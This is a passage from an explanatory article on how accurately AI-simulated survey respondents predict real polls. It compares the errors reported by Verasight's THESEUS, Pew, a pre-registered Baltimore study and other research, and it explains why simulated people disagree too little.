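That left 52 single-answer questions with a total of 305 answer options. The mean absolute error was 14.5 percentage points per option. With about six options per question, roughly 43 of every 100 simulated people would have to change their answer to match the survey.

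| Question or topic | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Whether restricting Black Lives Matter protests is acceptable | 2.5 points |
| Whether capitalism works for the average American | 3.4 points |
| Interest in visiting a "Trump Land" theme park | 3.8 points |
| All political questions | 12.1 points |
| All health care questions | 23.4 points |
| Whether customer service is getting better or worse | 27 points |
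| Personal experience of inadequate medical care | 30 points |
| Whether employers respect online degrees | 33 points |

Trump Land doesn't exist, and few pollsters had probably asked about it. The model's predictions were still close, presumably because people's interest in the park depends on what they think of Trump. Bad customer service is much more familiar, but knowing a person's party does little to predict their answers about it.

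The average error for political questions, which may be the most useful figure in the table, is three times the error for Trump approval in the first experiment, despite a newer model and personas that included each person's past vote. The result for presidential approval therefore overstates how well simulations do on politics in general. Some of the error must come from the method, because the researchers again took one answer from each persona. In its next study, Verasight asked for probabilities instead.

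### Sixteen questions for one simulator

Morris and colleagues designed THESEUS to give the technique the best chance of working. They took the personas' demographics from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau, and added the median income, racial makeup and 2020 vote of each persona's local area.

The statistical models assigned each persona a party, an ideology, a 2024 vote, a view of their own finances and a main source of news. The models drew on Verasight's own interviews with about 15,000 people in ten surveys between May 2025 and March 2026.

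GPT-5.4 reasoned about how each profile might shape the person's views before it gave probabilities for the 16 questions. The researchers then weighted the personas so that the sample's demographics matched the census and its politics matched Verasight's surveys.

GPT-5.4 never saw the real answers, but its personas' politics came from interviews with the same 15,000 people whose answers the simulation had to match. The simulation therefore started with the right mix of Democrats, Republicans and independents, which a client studying a new population might not have. Morris and colleagues estimate that the interviews alone would cost $65,000 to $70,000.

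The last column of the table below adjusts for the number of answer options. It shows how many of every 100 simulated people would have to change their answer to match the survey.

| Question | Options | Mean absolute error (points) | Would have to change, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much people had heard about the Venezuela strike | 5 | 12.8 | 32 |
| Tax cuts, social spending or the deficit | 4 | 11.0 | 22 |
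| Voting for a new party's candidate | 5 | 10.1 | 25 |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 | 14 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 3 | 8.8 | 13 |
| Direction of the country | 4 | 7.8 | 16 |
| Single-payer health care | 5 | 6.5 | 16 |
| Higher taxes on corporations and high earners | 6 | 6.1 | 18 |
| Pardons for the January 6 attack | 3 | 5.4 | 8 |
| New tariffs | 5 | 5.3 | 13 |
| More parties in Congress | 3 | 5.2 | 8 |
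| Military operation in Iran | 3 | 4.6 | 7 |
| Likelihood of voting | 5 | 4.3 | 11 |
| Easier immigration for skilled workers | 5 | 4.1 | 10 |
| Trump approval | 3 | 2.1 | 3 |
| Party vote for Congress | 3 | 1.8 | 3 |

The average error was 6.6 points. On party vote and Trump approval, THESEUS was nearly as accurate as a new poll of 1,000 people. Party, ideology and past vote account for more than 95 percent of the variation in answers to those two questions, and every profile contained all three. The error on the Venezuela question was seven times the error on party vote, or about twelve times after adjusting for the number of answer options.

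According to Verasight's summary of the study, the technique works only on "the questions everyone already polls". The two best results fit that description, but so do some of the bad ones. Pollsters constantly ask whether the country is heading in the right direction, and THESEUS's prediction for that question was off by 7.8 points. It did better on skilled immigration, even though the question presented the policy as part of the recent Abundance Agenda. Specific wording may partly explain these mixed results. The deportation question, for example, asked about deporting everyone regardless of criminal record or time in the country, which is harsher than the policy in many polls.

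Morris and colleagues also estimate how much of the 6.6-point error came from GPT-5.4. Their statistical models missed the national distribution of the five assigned traits by 3.6 points on average, so they attribute the other 3.0 points to GPT-5.4. This subtraction is doubtful, and GPT-5.4 was probably responsible for more than half of the error. Errors in a persona's party should matter most on the questions that depend most on party, but THESEUS got both of those questions nearly right. The weighting also brought the national mix of political traits back into line with the surveys.

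### Why more personas and more news didn't help

Raising the number of THESEUS personas from 500 to 5,000 barely helped, because more personas reduce chance error but not the model's systematic error.

Suppose that the systematic error on a question is 6.7 points, and that the probabilities the model gives to different personas have a standard deviation of 30 points. The chance error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of personas, which gives 1.3 points for 500 personas and 0.4 points for 5,000. The two kinds of error combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

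- 500 personas: √(6.7² + 1.3²) ≈ 6.8 points
- 5,000 personas: √(6.7² + 0.4²) ≈ 6.7 points

The inputs are illustrative, but the result matches the improvement Morris and colleagues found. Even an infinite number of personas would leave the error at 6.7.

Combining GPT with a second company's model, Anthropic's Claude, barely changed the average error either. If the two models had made unrelated mistakes, some should have cancelled out, so they probably share many wrong assumptions. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, reducing the error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points.

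Morris and colleagues gave the model a news briefing to help it answer questions about recent events, but this backfired because the model treated the briefing as instructions for how every persona should answer. Suppose a Democratic persona has a 10 percent chance of supporting a policy and a Republican persona has a 90 percent chance. If the briefing suggests that 40 percent of the country supports it, both personas move toward 40 percent. The simulation then loses the differences between people that the personas were built to capture.

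The variant of THESEUS that combined personas with a direct national estimate avoided this by keeping the estimate out of the prompt. It adjusted the probabilities afterward, multiplying every persona's odds of giving an answer by the same number. In the example, the two personas average 50 percent and the direct estimate is 40, so the target is their midpoint, 45. Multiplying the odds by about 0.58 moves the Democrat from 10 to 6 percent and the Republican from 90 to 84, which brings the average to 45 while keeping the two far apart.

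This adjustment helped, especially on difficult questions about recent events. But the improvement came from asking the model directly what the country thinks, which doesn't require personas. Morris and colleagues suggest that retraining a model on survey data might reduce the error further, though for a new event someone would first have to conduct the survey.

### Verasight's interest, and Pew's verdict

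Most of the evidence on new questions comes from Verasight, which has a commercial interest in simulated polls doing badly. The firm also chose the 16 questions for THESEUS, and the average error depends heavily on that choice. If half the questions had been as easy as party vote and Trump approval, and the other half as hard as the remaining 14 were on average, the average error would have been 4.6 points instead of 6.6.

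In the firm's favor, it published the full prompt, the wording of every question and the error on each, so readers can judge the questions separately. It also reported that THESEUS had cut the error on highly partisan questions by about 60 percent since its first experiments, even though that result doesn't help the firm sell interviews. The university researchers who studied Ukraine and South Korea, who don't have a polling business, found similar failures.

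Pew Research Center, which does not sell survey panels, reached a similar overall conclusion. In September 2026 it published an experiment comparing the results of high-quality polls with the answers of digital twins, which it built from profiles of people and ran on more than one AI model. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly and were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. Verasight's first experiment was also wrong about Black adults. It predicted that 85 percent disapproved of Trump, when the real figure was 70 percent. But the two organizations differ on which party is harder to simulate, because THESEUS was least accurate for Democrats.

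Pew's conclusion supports Verasight's claim that simulated polls are unreliable. But it covers all of Pew's questions together, including a group that Pew calls "timely and topical", so it doesn't measure how much accuracy drops when a question is new.

Pew isn't entirely neutral either. Two days before the study appeared, Deane promised in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (2026) that "real people, not machines, answer our surveys". A good result for simulated respondents would have been awkward for an organization that had just ruled them out. A failure would be more convincing from a firm that wanted the method to work. Gallup may eventually provide such a test, since Morris and colleagues report that it has begun to study whether simulated respondents could help its business.

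## Is novelty itself the cause?

New questions tend to differ from old ones in several ways. Verasight's zoning question had not been polled before and had no clear party line, and 29 percent of real respondents answered "don't know." Any of these three features could explain why GPT-4o-mini predicted the wrong side would lead, and each suggests a different reason why errors are generally larger on new questions.

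The first possible explanation is memorization. A model may do well on old questions because its training data included the published results, which don't exist for a new question. The second is that answers to the new question are only weakly linked to party, so the persona may contain nothing that helps to predict them. The third is that the people who took the real survey had no formed view and made up an answer on the spot, which left little for a model to predict.

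All three could be partly true, but they predict different errors.

| Question | If models recall published results | If models rely on party | If unformed views are the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new event that divides the parties | Large error | Small error | Small error |
| A much-polled subject with little link to party | Small error | Large error | Small error |
| An old partisan issue that few people have considered | Small error | Small error | Large error |

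### Polls taken after training

Bang and colleagues found a likely case of memorization in the General Social Survey, an American survey that social scientists have cited for decades. On 21 of its questions, Claude Fable 5.2 predicted the answers as accurately as a random sample of 345 respondents would, compared with samples of 13 to 79 on the study's six other survey programs. On a question that splits 60/40, a sample of 345 typically misses each share by about 2.6 points, a sample of 79 by 5.5, and a sample of 13 by almost 14.

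Easy questions don't seem to account for Fable's high figure of 345 respondents on the General Social Survey. Guessing equal shares for every option was worth 7.3 respondents on both that survey and the European Social Survey, so by that measure the two were equally easy. Yet Fable was worth only 45 respondents on the European questions. However, 21 questions is a small sample, and the second-best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was worth only 91 respondents.

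If recall explained the models' accuracy in general, their accuracy should fall sharply on polls taken after training. Bang and colleagues collected 250 questions from polls that began between 1 October and 6 November 2026. The GPT models' reported training cutoffs ranged from June 2024 to August 2025, and the Claude models' reported cutoff was June 2026. The sixteen models were worth 7 to 49 respondents on these polls, compared with 6 to 23 on the older surveys, and their ranking hardly changed.

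The models did better on the new polls partly because of where the polls came from. Of the 250 questions in the new polls, 149 came from the United States and the rest from Britain, Australia, Canada and five European Union countries. The older surveys covered much of Africa and Latin America, where even Fable's predictions were only as accurate as a sample of 17 respondents.

A fairer comparison uses only American questions. The older ones in this table are Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues compiled.

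| Source of the prediction | Worth on 160 older American questions | Worth on 149 new American questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 | 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38 | 44 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30 | 42 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 14 | 18 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8 | 6 |
| Equal shares for every option | 3.0 | 4.6 |

Eight of the sixteen models were worth more on the new questions, seven were worth less and one was worth the same. Fable was worth about a third less, so it may have memorized some of the Pew results. GPT-6.1 Sol was worth more, although its training data probably ended more than a year before the polls.

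The last row is a reason for caution because equal shares were a better guess on the new questions, which suggests that these were somewhat easier. Dividing each model's worth by that of equal shares shows how many times smaller the model's squared error was. This ratio fell for all sixteen models, from 10 to 9 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 26 to 12 for Fable. The new polls therefore show that models can do much more than repeat published results, but they don't rule out that models predict moderately worse when they lack published results or news.

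Familiar questions were easier to predict even when every result was new. Bang and colleagues also used five weekly polls from the same autumn, all taken after the model was trained. Fable's predictions were as accurate as a sample of 75 respondents on the 38 questions that appeared in more than one of these polls, and as accurate as a sample of 28 on the 208 that appeared only once. On a 60/40 question, those are errors of about 6 and 9 points. Both groups of questions came from the same period, so something else about the repeated questions must have helped. Pollsters had probably asked many of them for years, so earlier results could have been in the model's training data. Questions that pollsters repeat also tend to be about presidents and parties.

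More recent news would probably not have closed this gap. When the researchers showed Fable 29 results from other pollsters' surveys from the same week, its worth rose only from 30 to 31.

### Another year, or no answers at all

An older study, *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023), distinguishes how old a question's results are from whether it has any results at all. It uses answers that 68,846 people gave to 3,699 questions in the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2021, and reduces each answer to one of two options, such as agree or disagree.

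Their method predicts answers from three lists of numbers instead of personas. A small language model, Alpaca-7B, converts the wording of a question into the first list, so that questions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A second network learns a list for each respondent, based on that person's other answers, and one for each survey year. It then combines the three lists into a probability that the person would agree with the question.

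Kim and Lee tested the system by hiding a tenth of the data at a time and predicting it from the rest. They did this in three ways:

- **Filling in missing answers.** They hid individual answers at random, as if some people had skipped a question. The system could still learn from everyone else who answered it that year.
- **Reconstructing a year.** They hid every answer to a question from a given year, as if the survey had left it out. The system could learn from other years.
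- **Predicting a question never asked.** They hid every answer to a question in all years, which left the system with only its wording and people's answers to other questions.

In the table, AUC is the chance that the system gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen "agree" answer than to a randomly chosen "disagree" answer. Guessing would score 0.5. The last column compares the predicted and real shares of people who agreed.

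| Task | AUC | Shares predicted within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing answers | 0.868 | 91.9% |
| Reconstructing a year | 0.862 | 73.6% |
| Predicting a question never asked | 0.701 | 17.5% |

Even with a margin of 10 points, the system got only 34.3 percent of the shares right for questions never asked.

Distance in time reduced accuracy far less. Even when the nearest available answers were eight or more years away, the system ranked questions by their share of agreement almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96 (1 means two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated). For example, the survey stopped asking in 1996 about busing Black and white children to different schools, but the system's prediction for 2019 was close to that year's Gallup poll result.

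A lack of published results does not easily explain the drop in accuracy on questions treated as never asked. The survey had asked all of these questions and the results were public, so Alpaca's training data might have included some of them, yet the predictions were still poor. The system was also no less accurate on answers from 2021, which were very unlikely to be in its language model's training data.

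Kim and Lee's evidence on party is mixed. Of the question traits they studied, a strong link to ideology best predicted accuracy when the system reconstructed a year's answers. But on its own the link accounted for only about 5 percent of the differences in accuracy between questions, and the system predicted many nonpolitical answers well. It could use each person's other answers, which can reveal habits and values that a party label leaves out.

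These scores are dated because Alpaca is very small by current standards. Model size mattered a great deal for questions never asked, where the even smaller RoBERTa-large scored only 0.573. The contrast between the tasks is more informative than the scores. Old answers to the same question were nearly as useful as current ones, but answers to other questions were much less useful.

### THESEUS's sixteen questions, sorted again

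THESEUS did better on the recent military operation in Iran than on the old issue of DC statehood, the opposite of what one would expect from memorization. Morris and colleagues argue that the simulation works when stable political identity determines the answer. They attribute the larger errors to a mix of causes, including recent news, specialized knowledge and unsettled preferences.

The wording of the 16 questions allows a rough test of the party explanation. Six questions ask people to judge Donald Trump, his party, or something he did or promised. Four are about policies that divide left and right, and three are about the political system. The other three ask about the country's direction, how likely the person is to vote, and how much they had heard about Venezuela.

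| Type of question | Questions | Average error (points) | Would have to change, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, his party and his actions | Approval, vote for Congress, Iran, tariffs, January 6 pardons, deportation | 4.7 | 8 |
| Left-right policy | Skilled immigration, corporate taxes, single-payer health care, the budget | 6.9 | 17 |
| The political system | DC statehood, more parties, a new party's candidate | 8.0 | 15 |
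| Mood, voting and awareness | Direction of the country, likelihood of voting, Venezuela | 8.3 | 19 |

The order fits the party explanation, and the first group stands out more in the last column, which adjusts for the number of answer options. The question with the worst predictions also fits. It asked how much people had heard about the strike in Venezuela. Party might help to predict whether someone approves of a strike ordered by Trump, but it is much less useful for predicting whether they saw the news that week.

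Sixteen questions are too few to settle the matter, however. The low average in the first group depends heavily on the two easiest questions, presidential approval and the vote for Congress. Without them, the average rises to 6.1 points, not far below the average for left-right policy. The grouping is also a judgment made after the errors were known, and another reader might move deportation to the policy group.

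The test of whether recency matters is even weaker, because only two of the 16 questions, those on Venezuela and Iran, concern very recent events. Their average error was 8.7 points, compared with 6.3 for the other 14. This difference could be due to chance, since two questions picked at random from the 16 would have an average error at least as high as 8.7 points one time in six.

DC statehood doesn't fit the party explanation well either. Democrats in Congress generally support it and Republicans generally oppose it, so a persona's party should help predict the answer. The error could be large because many ordinary people have never thought about the issue, which would fit the third explanation.

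The prompt could also be the cause. Morris and colleagues told GPT-5.4 that on topics such as DC statehood, budget tradeoffs, third-party reform and deportation policy, "don't know" should often be the most probable answer from people who pay little attention to politics. The questions about statehood, the budget, a new party's candidate and deportation then produced the second- to fifth-largest errors. The researchers may have correctly identified the subjects on which opinion is hardest to predict. But most Americans had surely heard about deportation by 2025, and the model may have predicted too many "don't knows" there because it followed the instruction. The average error on each question isn't enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

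### Twenty-two questions registered in advance

The best evidence that a model can predict answers to new questions comes from *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026). Bafna, MacComas and colleagues registered their predictions on 8 July 2026, before the Baltimore Area Survey began its annual interviews, so no model could have memorized the real answers.

The researchers built a digital twin of each of the 1,271 people who took the survey in 2025. Each prompt contained a person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions, followed by the 2026 survey questions. The researchers used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and later compared its predictions with the answers of 1,161 residents. The 2026 survey drew a new sample, so the study tests predictions about the population and its subgroups, but not about individuals.

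The main test covered 22 questions on subjects such as local businesses, travel, housing and neighbors. Bafna and colleagues wanted to know whether a simulation could help survey designers choose between draft questions, so they tested rankings. For example, they ranked the questions by average simulated answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and checked whether the real answers produced the same order. They also ranked the questions by the difference between two groups, taking into account which group scored higher.

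Even a perfect prediction would not match every ranking, because the real survey contains chance error. To estimate this error, the researchers repeatedly split the real respondents into two random halves and compared their rankings. The last column of the table gives the typical rank correlation between the halves.

| Questions ranked by | Simulation and survey | Two halves of the survey |
|---|---|---|
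| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Difference between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and white residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The simulation ranked the city-county differences about as well as half of the real sample could. The model didn't need party to predict these answers, which counts against a narrow version of the party explanation. City residents had already described their streets and services in the 2025 survey, and GPT-4.1 could infer that they would also be less satisfied with nearby businesses. Accuracy may depend on whether the profile contains something closely related to the answer, with party as the most useful example in national politics.

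The failure on ideology is weaker evidence than it seems, because conservatives and liberals in Baltimore gave similar answers to most of these questions, differing by 0.15 standard deviations on average. The order of the real differences was therefore mostly noise, as the ceiling of 0.35 shows. The simulation still fell short of that ceiling, and it had also failed on ideology in an earlier trial with the 2024 survey.

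The simulation also predicted the direction of group differences much better than their size. When the researchers ignored direction and ranked questions only by how far apart the groups were, the correlation fell to 0.48 for city and county and to about zero for race and employment.

#### Were the newest questions harder?

Of the 22 questions, nine were new to the survey and had new answer scales, three were old questions with new scales, and ten had appeared in the 2024 survey. If novelty itself caused errors, the nine new questions should have been the hardest to predict.

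They were the easiest to predict. Bafna and colleagues publish the predicted and real averages for every question, and the table shows the typical gap between the two for each kind of question.

| Kind of question | Number | Average error, as a percentage of the scale | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New question and new answer scale | 9 | 5 | Fear of deportation (14) |
| Old question with a new answer scale | 3 | 9 | Ease of finding an equivalent home (19) |
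| Question asked in 2024 | 10 | 17 | How often people walk (37) |

The rankings mostly show the same pattern. Leaving out the ten questions from 2024 raised the correlation for average answers from 0.71 to 0.80 and for city-county differences from 0.88 to 0.92, but lowered it for race from 0.68 to 0.58.

The questions' topics probably explain this better than their novelty does. Four of the nine new questions were about neighborhood businesses, a topic the model predicted well. Several of the older ones were about people's own habits and plans. In the simulation, 85 percent of residents said they walked "a few times a week", compared with 16 percent of real residents. Simulated residents were also more likely to want to stay in their current home (75 percent, compared with 30 percent in the survey), and none of them had ridden a bicycle in the past month.

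One large error came from copying old answers. The survey asked whether people had opened their windows in the past 24 hours, a question that had also appeared in 2025. Every digital twin repeated the answer its person gave in 2025, so the simulation predicted that 64 percent had opened their windows. The real figure in 2026 was 37.5 percent. The model had each person's earlier answer to the same question but was still wrong, because the answer depends on the day.

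#### How far the Baltimore result goes

Predictions can rank questions correctly and still have large errors. If the true averages of three questions are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, predictions of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 have a perfect rank correlation, but each is 0.3 too high. The median error in Baltimore was only 6 percent of the scale, but the difference between the simulated and real answers was statistically significant on 20 of the 22 questions. Some of the most accurate predictions were also fairly safe. For example, the average answer about whether businesses influence the sense of community was 0.51 in both the simulation and the survey, and a model with no information might have predicted about the same.

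The model did have real information, though. Predicting each new question from the 2025 question with the most similar wording gave a correlation of only 0.22 for average answers. This was a weak baseline, since it matched questions about walking and cycling with one about attending religious services.

The correlation of 0.71 is uncertain because it is based on only 22 questions, and its 95 percent interval runs from 0.34 to 0.90. The researchers also corrected a coding error that had discarded valid simulated answers to four questions, without generating any new answers. Before the correction, the predictions exactly as registered have a correlation of 0.62 for average answers, and the employment result falls to 0.43 and no longer passes the registered test. The results for race and for city and county don't change.

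This leaves less conflict with Verasight's results than first appears. Bafna and colleagues asked mainly about everyday life in one city and gave the model 258 answers from each person. Verasight gave its models much less detailed profiles, asked about national policy as well, and scored them on the exact percentages.

### Experiments whose results were unpublished

Survey experiments provide a second test without memorized results. Researchers randomly divide people into groups, show each group a different text and compare the groups' average answers. The difference is the effect of the text. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 such experiments, with 476 effects and more than 105,000 American participants. They had GPT-4 simulate people in every group and calculated the effects from the simulated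 answers.

The predicted and real effects had a correlation of 0.85, or 0.90 for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended. The predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. In the team's final version, published in 2026, GPT-4 similarly did about as well as the pooled forecasts of many people. That version adds 15 very large studies, with 606 effects. The correlations for these studies were lower but still comparable to those of pooled experts.

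*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) made a similar comparison on one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the forecasts of 119 human experts. GPT-3.5's correlation was only 0.07, so this ability appeared quite suddenly between two generations of models.

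These results show that GPT-4 could predict people's reactions to material it had not seen. They don't show that it could predict what share of people hold an opinion, because an effect is the difference between two shares, and any error common to both cancels out. Suppose 50 percent of people support a policy, and 54 percent do after reading an argument for it. A simulation that predicts 70 and 76 percent is off by at least 20 points on each figure, but its predicted effect of 6 points is only 2 points larger than the real one.

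That example also overstates the effect, as GPT-4 systematically did. Correlation doesn't reflect this kind of error, because doubling every prediction would leave the correlation unchanged. Success at predicting differences also has limits. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method (2025)*, a review of such work, notes that Hewitt and colleagues found low correlations for experiments outside surveys and for predictions of how an effect would vary with traits such as gender and ethnicity.

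Matching human forecasters is a different standard from matching a poll, because forecasters are also guessing. A model that predicts an experiment's result as well as they do may be useful for choosing which experiment to run, but it can still be much less accurate than the experiment.

### Unpolled, post-cutoff and unconsidered questions

Of the ways a question can be new, a recent date alone seems to reduce accuracy the least. Models whose training had ended more than a year earlier predicted new American polls roughly as well as old ones. Events make predictions worse mainly when they break an established pattern, as happened to GPT-3.5 with Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

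The lack of earlier results reduces accuracy more, but how much depends on what other information the model has. Kim and Lee's system lost most of its accuracy when it had no answers to a question from any year. In Baltimore, the entirely new questions were no harder to predict than the others, probably because the 258 earlier answers included related ones. Predictions for an unpolled question therefore seem least reliable when neither the profile nor similar polls give much information about the answer. The zoning question fits this description, as do those on customer service and online degrees, where the errors were around 30 points.

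Nobody has properly tested the effect of unformed views. Kim and Lee found lower accuracy on questions that more people left unanswered, but their measure combined "don't know" responses with refusals and questions that didn't apply to the person. THESEUS's results are hard to interpret because of the instructions in its prompt. A direct test would have to establish whether people had thought about a question before, or ask the same people again to see whether their answers held, and none of these studies did either.

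Accurately predicting a survey's overall result is no substitute for such a test. Suppose 1,000 people have never considered a question and each answers by tossing a coin. A model that predicts a 50/50 split will be almost exactly right about the group but right about any one person only half the time. If these people instead leaned toward whichever option the question made sound more attractive, the model might predict that too, but its accuracy would not mean that anyone had held the opinion before the survey.

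## Why do simulated people disagree too little?

In 2023, a team of political scientists had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) answer as 7,530 people who had taken the American National Election Studies survey in 2016 or 2020. The survey asks people to rate groups such as Muslims, Democrats or conservatives on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The team gave ChatGPT a persona for each person that included party and ideology as well as demographics, and generated 30 sets of ratings per person.

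For all 11 groups in the main comparison, ChatGPT's average rating was within one standard deviation of people's average, and the groups ranked in nearly the same order. Falling within one standard deviation is a lenient test, because people's ratings vary so widely. The simulated ratings varied much less, especially for racial and religious groups. They also overstated partisans' hostility to the other side by 10 to 20 points.

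A researcher who used these simulated ratings to plan a real study would have interviewed far too few people. Suppose the study is meant to test whether partisans' preference for their own side has grown since 2012. A 99 percent chance of detecting the change requires roughly 18.4 × (standard deviation / change)² people. In the real data, the standard deviation was 31.4 points and the change was 7.8, so the study needs about 300 people. In the simulated data, the figures were 16.1 and 12.5, and the team's exact calculation gave only 33.

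The simulated relationships between traits and ratings were often wrong too. The team estimated how strongly each trait, such as age or income, was associated with each rating, and 48 percent of the estimates differed significantly between the real and simulated data. In about a third of those cases, the simulated relationship ran in the opposite direction. Results also depended on the prompt and the date. Leaving party and ideology out of the persona greatly increased the errors for political groups, and the same prompt gave less extreme ratings in July 2023, after OpenAI had updated the model, than it had in April.

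Models newer than GPT-3.5 also produce too little disagreement. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 47 language models answer 68 questions about work as 100 real Lithuanian employees, each described by eleven facts such as age, education and position. Nearly everyone gives some questions higher scores than others. After the researchers removed such differences between questions, 81 percent of the variation in the real employees' answers remained, compared with 53 percent for the median model and 40 percent for OpenAI's recent GPT-6 Luna. Eleven models released in the months before the study scored no better than older ones on an overall measure of similarity to the human data.

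### An accurate topline with too little disagreement

A simulation can exactly match the overall result of a poll and the overall spread of answers, yet leave out most of the disagreement within groups. For example, in an invented country, half the people are Democrats and half are Republicans, and a pollster asks whether they support a policy.

| | Real people | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Support among Democrats | 80% | 100% |
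| Support among Republicans | 30% | 10% |
| Topline | 55% | 55% |
| Variance within parties | 0.185 | 0.045 |
| Variance between parties | 0.0625 | 0.2025 |
| Total variance | 0.2475 | 0.2475 |

The variance within one party is the share in favor multiplied by the share against. That is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the real Democrats and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the real Republicans, an average of 0.185. The variance between parties is the square of each party's distance from the topline, which is 0.25² for the real parties and 0.45² for the simulated ones.

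Party accounts for a quarter of the real variation but more than four-fifths of the simulated variation. Two real Democrats chosen at random have a 32 percent chance of disagreeing about the policy, whereas simulated Democrats never disagree because they all support it. A campaign therefore couldn't use the simulated Democrats to study why some real ones oppose the policy.

Simulations of surveys with many questions can also lose variety by making each person's views more consistent than real people's are. In the Lithuanian survey, the average correlation between two answers was 0.25 among the 100 real employees and 0.36 in the median model's simulation. A simulated employee who welcomes change at work is thus too likely to be enthusiastic about the survey's other topics. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, looked for a similar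 problem in social and political attitudes, comparing 28 models with Americans' answers to 52 questions in the 2024 General Social Survey. They concluded that simulated people misrepresent how human beliefs relate to one another.

### What narrows the answers?

Training a language model to predict text should preserve disagreement, as long as the text contains it. During initial training, a model scores best by matching the frequencies in the text. If a sentence ends in "yes" 70 percent of the time and "no" 30 percent of the time, the model scores best by giving "yes" a probability of exactly 70 percent. If it gave "yes" 100 percent, it would receive an enormous penalty whenever "no" appeared. One common explanation for why simulated people disagree too little, that models learn to produce the likeliest text and so give the typical answer, is therefore only partly right.

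The text a model learns from may not contain the full range of people's views. People with strong views write more about politics than people without them, and much of the training text about Republicans or Mormons was written by people outside those groups. Bafna and colleagues cite earlier research in which simulated members of a group seemed more alike than the real members are. Unrepresentative text could cause this even in a model that had learned the text perfectly.

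#### Training a model to be an assistant

Stronger evidence points to post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give responses that people like. A base model has not been through this stage. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave models simple random tasks, such as answering A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent of the time. They ran each task 200 times and measured the total variation distance between the results and the target. The table shows the average distance over five tasks.

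| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Another model, OLMo-2, could be tested at every stage of post-training, and its error rose at each one, from 0.24 to 0.44 overall. Other kinds of additional training did not have this effect. A version of Qwen trained on trillions of extra words and symbols, mostly without instructions, had an error of only 0.17.

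Post-training alters the billions of numbers that determine a model's behavior. In the most convincing test, Jang and colleagues varied the size of that alteration from zero to 125% of the original. The larger the alteration, the worse the models did. This is good evidence that post-training causes the problem, at least in small models, though not all of it, because every base model also failed on the two tasks that called for five options with unequal probabilities.

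OpenAI's GPT-4o usually repeated the same answer. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, it chose 42 in 78 percent of runs. When told not to pick 42, it usually chose 37. On the 70/30 task, it answered A all 200 times.

Researchers often raise the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more likely, to get more varied answers. The model gives each answer an internal score. The odds between two answers are *e* raised to a power, which is the gap between their scores divided by the temperature. On some of the tasks the gap was 14, so at a temperature of 1 the odds are about 1.2 million to one. A 70/30 split requires the gap divided by the temperature to be about 0.85, which would take a temperature of about 17. OpenAI's maximum is 2, which still leaves odds of about 1,100 to one.

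#### An assistant playing a Republican

Post-training may also exaggerate the differences between groups. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 Pew questions about the economy. The models answered in their own words as, for example, a Republican or a Protestant, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's answer options. The gaps between the six groups measured averaged about 70 percent of their real size in the base models and about twice their real size in the post-trained models.

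Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a base model can write directly as many kinds of people, whereas a post-trained model has one default character, the helpful assistant. On this account, when the post-trained model is told to answer as a Republican, it responds as an assistant playing a Republican and exaggerates the role. They also mention the possibility that post-training simply makes all output less varied, which could exaggerate group differences without any role-playing. If 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of another agree with a statement, a model that always gives each group's more common answer will turn a 10-point gap into a 100-point gap.

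#### Choosing an answer or stating probabilities

Models often estimate disagreement more accurately when they predict percentages than when they answer as individual people. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 questions from Pew surveys. When it answered once for each of 100 personas, the total variation distance from the real results was 0.46, meaning that almost half of the simulated people would have had to change their answers to match those results. When it stated the expected percentages in a single reply, the distance was 0.22. A difference remained even when the personas were drawn from the actual people who had answered each question.

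They also checked how much a single persona's answers vary. For each of 100 combinations of question and persona, they asked the question 50 times. In 57 of the combinations, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time.

The contrast was even larger on the random tasks, where GPT-4o's error was 0.52 when it gave one answer at a time and 0.03 when it described the distribution. But those prompts stated the target, so GPT-4o could describe it well just by copying it. The Pew questions are better evidence because the model had to supply the percentages itself.

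### Missing ignorance

People also differ in whether they have an opinion at all, and simulations are particularly bad at predicting this. The Baltimore study asked residents about 11 neighborhoods, including which ones they knew nothing about. The digital twins of Bafna and colleagues predicted that 4 percent of residents knew nothing about a neighborhood called Homeland, but the actual figure was 56 percent.

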